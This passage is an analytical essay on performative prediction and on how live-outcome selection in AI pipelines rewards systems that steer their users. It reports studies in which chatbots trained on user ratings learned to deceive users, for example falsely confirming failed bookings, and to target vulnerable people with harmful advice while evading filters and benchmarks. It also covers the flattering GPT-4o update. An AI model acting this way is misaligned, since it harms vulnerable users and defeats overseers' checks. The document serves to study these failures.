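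Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the difficulty is knowing whether the reward does capture what users want, and checking the model on the same outcome doesn't help with that. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the open-source project RLinf describes a small version of Cursor's loop. This version trains on whether users accept a suggestion, then runs an A/B test on whether the acceptance rate has gone up. Any trick that wins acceptance in training will also win it in the test. Cursor is better protected because it watches several measures and runs a frozen benchmark before each release. The benchmark would catch a model that had become worse at coding on the stored tasks. But if only the tone has changed, a test of correctness will pass the model, and the live measures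 may well improve.

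## When a system changes the data it is scored on

If one version of Composer teaches developers to write shorter requests, Cursor trains the next version on shorter requests.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and therefore the result. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still be accurate under some conditions. Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will win a share ŷ of the vote, and publishing the forecast moves the real share to R(ŷ). If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true even after publication.

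*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. It calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be the settings of a model, such as its weights, and let z be one case, usually some features together with an outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that case, so lower is better. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that arises once the model with settings θ is in use. The average loss of a model θ on any distribution Q is

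Risk(θ, Q) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from Q

Ordinary machine learning picks the θ with the lowest risk on one fixed Q. The *performative risk* is instead the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both the answers and the questions.

Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively optimal*, written θ_PO, if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is *performatively stable*, written θ_PS, if it has the lowest risk on the data that it brought about itself:

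θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

Stability is easy to check, because a team that deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains gets the same model back. Optimality is much harder to check, because the data from one deployment do not show what would have happened under another model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares a stable point to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the model even if a different one would do better once people had adjusted to that one.

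### Three outer loops in these terms

Perdomo and colleagues write about predictive models, so applying their definitions to pipeline searches is an interpretation. Let θ stand for a candidate, and let the loss be 1 for a failed task and 0 for a solved one. The common ways of running an outer loop then look like this:

- With one frozen dataset, collected while an earlier system φ was in use, the loop minimizes Risk(θ, D(φ)). This is a single ordinary fit.
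- If the team replaces the dataset after each release, the loop minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)), where θₜ is the version now in use. This is repeated retraining, and if it settles, it settles at a stable point.
- If the loop scores each candidate on its own live outcomes, it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), so it is looking for the performative optimum.

At the two extremes, *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) matches training on historical data with the single fit, and A/B testing with the search for the optimum. The paper adds that the distinction applies to objectives other than predictive accuracy, as it must to cover support assistants and coding agents.

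Online reinforcement learning is harder to classify because its reward is live but each update treats the incoming requests as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a similar procedure, repeated gradient descent, and show that under suitable conditions it converges to the stable point rather than the optimum. By analogy, live training of this kind moves toward a stable point, whereas an A/B test between two finished versions can, if it runs long enough, reward a version for changing the requests themselves.

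### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The feature X is +1 or −1, and the chance that the outcome Y equals 1 is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)X

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error (Y − 1/2 − θX)². The number μ is the strength of the link between X and Y when the forecast has no influence, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. This μ is different from the scoring rule μ in the earlier formulas. The numbers below use μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

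In an invented example, a tutoring app shows every student a predicted chance of passing Friday's test. X is +1 for students who did the homework and −1 for those who didn't. If the app shows everyone 50%, the pass rate is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. Students study harder when they see a high number and give up more easily when they see a low one.

Write a for the true slope, μ + εθ. The expected loss has a part that comes from the randomness of the outcome, 1/4 − a², and a part that comes from a wrong forecast, (a − θ)². They add up to 1/4 − 2aθ + θ². On data that the team has already collected, a is a fixed number, and the best θ is simply a. After deployment a moves with θ, and the performative risk becomes

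PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ²

The first fit uses data from when the app showed everyone 50% (θ = 0), so it gives θ = μ = 0.1. Retraining on the data that follow gives 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1333. The performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast for students with homework | Share who actually pass | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
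| First fit | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable point | 0.1333 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Live optimum | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The live optimum has the lowest loss of the three but the worst forecast for these students. Its slope of 0.2 overstates the true slope of 0.15. This overstatement lowers the loss because it makes the students easier to predict. The unavoidable part of the loss is 0.2275 when 65% of a group pass and 0.2322 when 63.3% pass. The forecast error adds back only 0.0025.

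The app now forecasts a 30% chance of passing for students without the homework, and 35% of them pass. If it had told everyone 50%, 40% of these students would have passed. The loss is lower with the 30% forecast because more of them fail, as predicted.

The incentive is real but small. Under the sample-size rule for A/B tests, a team would need about 86,000 students per version to tell the optimum from the stable point, so most teams would never detect the difference. A stronger influence would be easier to detect and also more harmful.

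A prediction can also work against itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and give those students extra help. In the coin model, this is a negative ε. With ε = −0.25, the stable point is 0.08 and the live optimum is 0.067, so the optimum now understates the difference between the groups. At the optimum, students without the homework see a forecast of 43.3% and 41.7% of them pass, compared with 42% under the stable model. A more accurate warning would bring them more help, but help makes their results harder to predict. Live selection on accuracy can therefore favor models that reduce help, as well as models that cause harm.

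Good accuracy after release doesn't show that a model had no effect on outcomes, either. At the stable point in the table, the forecasts match the results exactly, although they raised one group's pass rate from 60% to 63.3% and lowered the other group's by the same amount. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a more general result, constructing predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

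### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Each symbol is a limit on how abruptly something can change.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If the settings move by some distance, the data may move by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far.
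- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the case or the settings change a little.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. The loss must curve upwards at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature γ, so that every dataset has one clear best model.

If the bowl is steep, slightly different data lead to a slightly different model. If people also react only slightly to the different model, each round of retraining changes less than the one before. After k rounds the remaining distance satisfies

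‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

In the coin example, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, and each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap.

Perdomo and colleagues show that all the conditions matter by giving counterexamples in which retraining never settles once any one of them fails. One example can be pictured as an app that predicts the chance θ that a road will jam. If θ is at least one half, everybody avoids the road and it stays clear. If θ is lower, everybody takes it and it jams. Retraining on yesterday's traffic gives forecasts that alternate endlessly between 1 and 0, each of them completely wrong. No stable point exists because drivers' response changes abruptly at one half. The optimal forecast is exactly one half, which still has a loss of 0.25.

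Retraining a model can also mislead a team when people react smoothly to its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) discusses hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk score leads to follow-up care, which keeps some of those patients out of hospital. A model retrained on the results can treat them as low-risk and underestimate the risk for later patients who get no follow-up.

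Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable point lies within 2·L_z·ε/γ of every optimum, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the case. This upper bound is often loose. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5, while the actual gap is 0.067. Fybish and Susnjak note that, without such conditions, a stable point can even have the highest performative risk of any available model.

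### Learning and steering

There are now two ways to get a low loss. For any earlier system φ, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk as follows:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first term is the loss on the existing data, which a model lowers by *learning*, or fitting people as they are. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from the change in people, which a model lowers by *steering*, or changing people so that they are easier to fit. The equation is true by definition, but it lets us split the coin results into these two terms, with φ as the app that told everyone 50%.

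| Model | Loss on the old data | Change through influence | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.2400 | −0.0050 | 0.2350 |
| Stable point | 0.2411 | −0.0089 | 0.2322 |
| Live optimum | 0.2500 | −0.0200 | 0.2300 |

On the old data, the live optimum has a loss of 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for every student. All of its improvement on that loss comes from steering. The live optimum ranks last of the three on a frozen benchmark but first under live selection.

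The bracketed term does not separate good influence from bad. Two helpdesk candidates changed the mix of tickets, one by teaching users and the other by wearing them out, and this term accounted for each one's whole lead over the original version. Philosophers have a similar disagreement. Some think performativity can be beneficial, while others want to model people's reactions and correct for them. Fybish and Susnjak, who describe this disagreement, report that Khosrowi finds neither position satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model and make it less credible, and the second may throw away real benefits.

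### Performative power

How much steering is worth depends on how far a system can move people at all. Hardt and colleagues measure this as *performative power*:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

U is the set of people who use the system, and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as the models it could deploy. For each person u, z(u) is their current data, z_f(u) is what their data would be after action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. So P is the largest average change in people's data that any one action could cause.

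Their main result about selection is the inequality

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L_z·P

where θ_SL is the model that ordinary supervised learning picks from the existing data. The reasoning takes only a few lines:

1. Every possible deployment leaves people's data within an average distance P of where they are today, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart.
2. Moving from the old data to the data that θ_SL brings about can therefore raise its loss by at most 2·L_z·P.
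3. On the old data θ_SL is at least as good as θ_PO, because that is how the firm chose it.
4. Moving θ_PO from the old data to its own can lower its loss by at most another 2·L_z·P.

If P is close to zero, a firm can do almost no better than to learn from the data it has. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. Similarly, an outer loop that selects on a frozen benchmark loses very little by ignoring its candidates' influence when that influence is small. The argument also covers a choice among a handful of pipelines, because none of its four steps requires θ to be a list of numbers.

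The inequality guarantees a small loss only when P is very small. With a loss of 0 or 1, and a distance of 1 between any two different cases, L_z is 1. To be sure of losing no more than one percentage point, the team needs P to be at most 0.0025, which means no candidate may change the data of more than one user in 400, on average. The actual loss may be much smaller. In the coin example, the first fit loses 4ε²μ²/(1 − 2ε) relative to the live optimum, which is 0.005 at ε = 0.25 and about 0.00003 at ε = 0.025. Reducing the influence to a tenth therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about 190.

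High performative power makes it possible to gain from steering, but it doesn't ensure that any candidate will.

In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalizing decisions to each user increases it. Competition reduces it, and it falls to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services and customers always move to the better offer. A customer with a billing problem can't take it to another company's support team, so a small firm's support assistant may have more power over its users than a popular translation app has over its own.

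Power can be estimated by experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do this for Google and a price-comparison site, starting from online experiments which found that consistently ranking a top search result lower could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. They reduce this by a fifth because the second position matters less than the first. They also assume that 80% of the site's search visits come from Google, and that 70% of those come while the site ranks in the top two. This gives Google influence over about 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). A pipeline team could do something similar with an A/B test by comparing the requests that arrive in each group as well as the scores. A clear difference in the requests would put a lower limit on P for the candidates under test.

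### Where the model fits pipelines poorly

The convergence theorem assumes that θ moves through a continuous space, as model weights do. A harness search chooses among separate candidates, such as a reworded prompt and a new search tool, with no obvious distance between them. The definitions of stable and optimal still apply to a finite list of candidates, but the list may not contain a stable one.

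A benchmark that a team refreshes after each release can be more erratic than either a frozen benchmark or a live test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has two coding assistants. One explains every change and solves 80% of beginners' requests and 70% of experts'. The other writes only code and solves 60% and 85%. If the team deploys the explaining assistant, users learn, and soon three quarters of the requests are at expert level. The explaining assistant solves 72.5% of this new mix and the code-only one would solve 78.8%, so the code-only one scores higher on a refreshed benchmark. If the team then switches, and users forget or leave until three quarters of the requests come from beginners, the code-only assistant solves 66.3% and the explaining one would solve 77.5%. The team switches back, and the cycle repeats. Live selection would keep the explaining assistant, because it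 solves 72.5% of the requests it receives after deployment, while the code-only one solves 66.3% of those it receives.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work that measures sensitivity by the model's outputs instead of its settings. That suits pipelines better, since users react to what an assistant does, not to its code.

A bigger difficulty is time. In the basic model, D(θ) is the state that people reach once they have finished adjusting, however long that takes. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants can take years to work out what a bank rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues review a *stateful* version, in which the data also depend on the data of the period before. In its simplest form a share λ of the population stays as it was in each period and the rest respond to the current model:

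Qₜ = λQₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)D(θ)

If a tenth of users adjust each week, λ is 0.9. Only 19% of the shift has happened after two weeks, and 90% takes about 22 weeks. A two-week A/B test would therefore miss most of the steering, whether good or bad. This puts a short live test between selecting on a frozen benchmark and selecting on performative risk. The basic model also assumes that a version always produces the same data, regardless of which versions came before it. This assumption fails if users learn to describe a fault with a new assistant, because they don't unlearn it when the team goes back to the old one.

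Most A/B tests also expose only part of the population. If 5% of drivers get a new navigation app, the side street it recommends may stay clear, and the jam appears only when everyone has the app. Hardt and colleagues must assume that users don't affect one another to extend a result from individual viewers to a whole platform. That assumption may be reasonable for search advertisements, but it is less reasonable for assistants that share a queue or edit the same code.

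Nobody knows the full distribution map, which gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying each version θ. A team observes D(θ) only for versions it has deployed, so observing another point requires another deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records such a map. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset and add an assumed rule for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula to simulate how applicants adjusted their finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation.

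A team could assume a general shape for the map, deploy a few versions, fit the shape to the results and then optimize on the fitted map. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this can need far less data than trying out versions blindly. More data will reduce the error from small samples, but not the error from assuming the wrong shape. A smooth shape may be a fair guess for weights that move by small steps, but it is much harder to justify for a search whose next candidate may have a tool that no earlier one had.

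## Experiments and incidents in which selection rewarded influence

In the coin example, the forecast with the lowest live loss gets that loss by making students easier to predict. But a real search can only select such a forecast if it finds one, and many learning methods never will because they treat the data as fixed. Researchers can test whether an outer loop changes that.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, reports the first tests of this kind. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their name for the effect that the paper on performative prediction described in the same year, and they wanted to know which learning algorithms would exploit it. They worry that a news recommender could raise its score by making readers more predictable if developers judge it on how well it predicts clicks.

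### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives with four terms. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

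The tiresome helpdesk assistant has an incentive to drive people away as soon as the team uses the live score. If the assistant learns from one ticket at a time, its training never links an irritating reply today to a ticket that doesn't arrive next month, so the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares monthly success rates does capture that link. Even then, the search may not favor driving people away, because there may be no tiresome candidates, or a better answering method may raise the score more.

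Developers already hide incentives routinely. For example, a model would always score higher if it memorized the test answers, so developers keep the answers away from it. Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them fixed. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds after hearing a good argument.

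### Two tests for short-sighted learners

A learner that doesn't pursue an incentive may be too weak to find it, or just unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should act on it. In both, the learner can gain by changing its environment, and it passes by not doing so.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the total squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss in that round. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the first number in the previous round, in which case the second is exactly zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in this round and removes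 σ² from the next. If σ² is 1, the average loss per round falls from 2 to about 1.25.

The dilemma test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by ½ and raises the next round's by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test and represents any sacrifice of current reward that makes the environment more rewarding later.

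A little algebra shows how an outer loop can reverse the result. Suppose a learner cooperates with a steady probability p. Its average reward is then

p − p/2 − ½ = p/2 − ½

The learner's own training and the outer loop use the same rewards but push cooperation in opposite directions. Training treats the previous move as fixed, so more cooperation lowers the learner's reward at a rate of ½. The outer loop compares whole learners, and one that cooperates a lot now probably did so in the last round too, so across learners the reward rises with cooperation at a rate of ½.

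### What the outer loop changed

The outer loop in these experiments was *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it scores them, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' weights along with their settings, it can directly preserve a learner that has drifted into cooperating.

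Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time, while population-based training with large populations often failed them, even though the loss and rewards were the same. Larger populations and shorter intervals between outer-loop steps both raised the failure rate. A larger population (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the dilemma test) is more likely to contain an outlier that cooperates unusually often, which the outer loop then copies. Shorter intervals leave less time for each learner's own training to move it back towards defecting.

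Surprisingly, the effect also appeared at T = 1, when the outer loop selects on reward from a single round. For example, if five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and one then switches to defecting, it earns ½ and the outer loop copies it over another learner. From the next round on, the original defector earns −½, because its own previous move now counts against it. Its copy earns ½ once and then also drops to −½. The remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying them over the defectors. This works without looking ahead because a learner's present behaviour is evidence of its recent behaviour.

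Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which adjusted the weights to maximize total reward over the last T rounds, produced cooperation only when T was above 1, so looking over a longer period is enough on its own to produce cooperation. The link between past and present behaviour can also be enough. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. Those runs needed a particular starting state and a planted first memory, so they show that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

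The interval result doesn't apply directly to a helpdesk. In population-based training, short intervals weaken the short-sighted inner training, but a search over prompts and tools usually has no inner training to weaken, and a short live test mostly gives users less time to change. The population-size result applies better. The harness searches described earlier try tens of candidates, far fewer than 1,000, but a coding agent that reads the logs doesn't have to rely on a lucky outlier.

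### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interests them. They also become a little more interested in its topic.

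The outer loop trained 20 recommenders and compared them every 10 steps on how accurately they predicted clicks. These recommenders became accurate sooner than those without an outer loop. Their mix of readers also shifted faster, and their readers' interests changed faster and more. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

The extra influence appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, the ones with an outer loop influenced their readers less than ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a team could test a weak system, find nothing, and see the problem only after an upgrade. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation, so a real team couldn't use it as a warning threshold.

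Every recommendation in the simulation changes readers, so ordinary recommenders changed them too, and the outer loop only increased the effect. The result also depended on assuming that the starting mix of readers was roughly even and that readers came and went faster than their interests changed. Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, rotating learners through copies of the environment, worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

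### Language models and simulated users

The learners in those tests had a handful of settings or a single hidden layer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a real chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round of training, the researchers took 160 conversations from each scenario, treated the 10 rated highest as if they had received a thumbs-up and the 10 rated lowest as if they had received a thumbs-down, and updated the chatbot on those 20. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

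They wrote four scenarios:

- *Therapy talk.* A user struggles with something like gambling, drinking or theft, and half wants permission to carry on.
- *Booking assistance.* The chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel or show, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure.
- *Action advice.* A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. What the user then does affects how they rate the rest of the conversation.
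- *Political questions.* A user's question gives away their opinion.

Within a few rounds the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. It encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to take medicine from her workplace and sell it, and told her how to avoid detection. It told travellers that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the risks of whatever the undecided users were considering, and it agreed with extreme political views. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

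Williams and colleagues acknowledge that making every user easy to exploit is unrealistic, so they reran the therapy scenario with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users rated sound advice highly, and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize them from notes about their character and gave harmful replies only to them. It learned to do this even when the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the two groups looked the same at the start, the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation and made mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

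Behaviour like this is hard to see in an average. Even if everyone in the vulnerable 2% got harmful advice, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it.

### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The simpler one, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, reduced the harm only slightly, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

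The other was a filter, in which a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking at all. The filter missed this, although it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

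Frozen benchmarks also failed to reveal the harm, so a release check based on them would have approved these chatbots. The researchers tested the harmful chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) and one for toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. In the version with 2% vulnerable users, there was no difference. Adding the safety examples could even improve the scores while the chatbot still gave harmful advice in the therapy scenario.

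The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The booking tool always failed, and people who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it at first. Most of the behaviour is also not influence in the strict sense, because each therapy conversation lasted one reply and the chatbot earned its rating by pleasing users as they already were. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. Action advice comes closest to influence, because the user's own decision changed the later ratings. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to 10 steps, where longer-term influence might have been rewarded, but training became unstable and the harm did not grow. The study provides good evidence that a chatbot trained on ratings learns to find vulnerable people, but little evidence that it learns to change them over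 time.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four scenarios and trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on an even mix of vulnerable and other users. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable group. Larger models did less harm in the therapy scenario (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) but more in action advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72).

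To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the action-advice scenario to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The link reversed only when they also explicitly labelled the vulnerable users and took out the hints in the users' writing style. Larger models seem to be better at heeding explicit warnings and at noticing when someone wants approval. Since developers write the system prompt and choose which notes about users a model sees, two pipelines built on the same model could respond differently to the same live reward.

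Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether frozen safety benchmarks could predict which models would go wrong, and found only one of seven useful, the sycophancy benchmark. Models that did well on it were much less harmful in the action-advice scenario (−0.87), but it did not reliably predict harm in the therapy scenario. Testing the models on the scenarios themselves before training didn't help much either. The 4, 7 and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 all showed no difference between the two groups of users before training, yet the 4-billion version became worse than the two smaller versions.

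Eshuijs and colleagues' training method compares five answers to the same message, whereas Williams and colleagues kept the extremes of 160 conversations. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the larger pool lets in rare harmful replies that safety training would otherwise keep out. This resembles the population effect in Krueger's tests, where more learners meant more outliers to copy. But Eshuijs and colleagues also used language models as users, and a second model agreed poorly with the first model's ratings.

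Experiments with real people support one assumption behind these simulations, that users reward flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again. They also came away with more extreme opinions and a higher view of their own intelligence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on an experiment that followed users over time. Users who could choose between a neutral, a challenging and a sycophantic assistant still preferred the sycophantic one.

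That comes closer to influence than anything in the simulations. If talking to friends starts to feel like hard work, people may talk to the chatbot more, and a search that rewards returning users would favour the version that caused this. None of these studies ran such a search, so the claim that it would favour that version is a guess.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT models learn from several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but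 OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The candidate then went through the usual checks:

1. The offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
2. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.
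3. A small A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI weighed two sets of good numbers against a few people's impressions and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In those few days ChatGPT flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

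*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow many candidates down to a handful, then ran A/B tests on those. The version known internally as HH stood out, and users were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The Decoder, citing the same reporting, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company.

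Neither the offline tests nor the A/B test caught the fault. The offline tests didn't measure it, and the A/B test rewarded it if users preferred HH partly because it was agreeable. The expert testers came closest, but they had only an impression that they couldn't put a number on. Full release exposed the fault because some of the people who disliked the new tone complained loudly. Cursor's argument that real users report a model's tricks was partly right in this case, but the reports came only after everyone had the update.

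OpenAI describes a reward that tends to favour agreeable answers, and nothing in its account suggests that the model or the search planned to influence users. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model flatter users on purpose to increase engagement. He calls the flattery an error in training and evaluation, and thinks the thumbs-up signal was too easy to over-optimize. That is plausible, but if the newspaper is right, OpenAI deliberately chose return rates as a measure.

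The episode also doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. OpenAI made several changes together and published no comparison with the signal removed. It also isn't clear whether the update changed users enough to affect later scores, or only pleased them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with answers that people regret a week later. It would also give influence more time to affect the reward, and in Krueger's dilemma test a longer view was enough to make learners act for later gain.

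### Field experiments on ranked feeds

Social media companies were selecting on live outcomes long before today's chatbots. An engagement-ranked feed predicts which posts a person will click, share or linger on and puts those at the top. These feeds are a good place to test whether this kind of selection changes people substantially, because researchers can switch the ranking off for some users and compare them with the rest.

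The largest such effort covered Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the number of posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

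These results count against the claim that engagement ranking quickly remakes its users' politics, but they have limits. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The comparison group therefore didn't see the usual algorithm throughout. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and three months without one may not undo the earlier effects.

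Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that last point in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using the choice X offers between a ranked and a chronological feed. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved opinions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, towards conservative positions. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between parties.

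Experiments can also change partisan hostility if they alter the right posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hatred of the other party changed how warmly they felt towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change for an individual, but not for an experiment that lasted only ten days.

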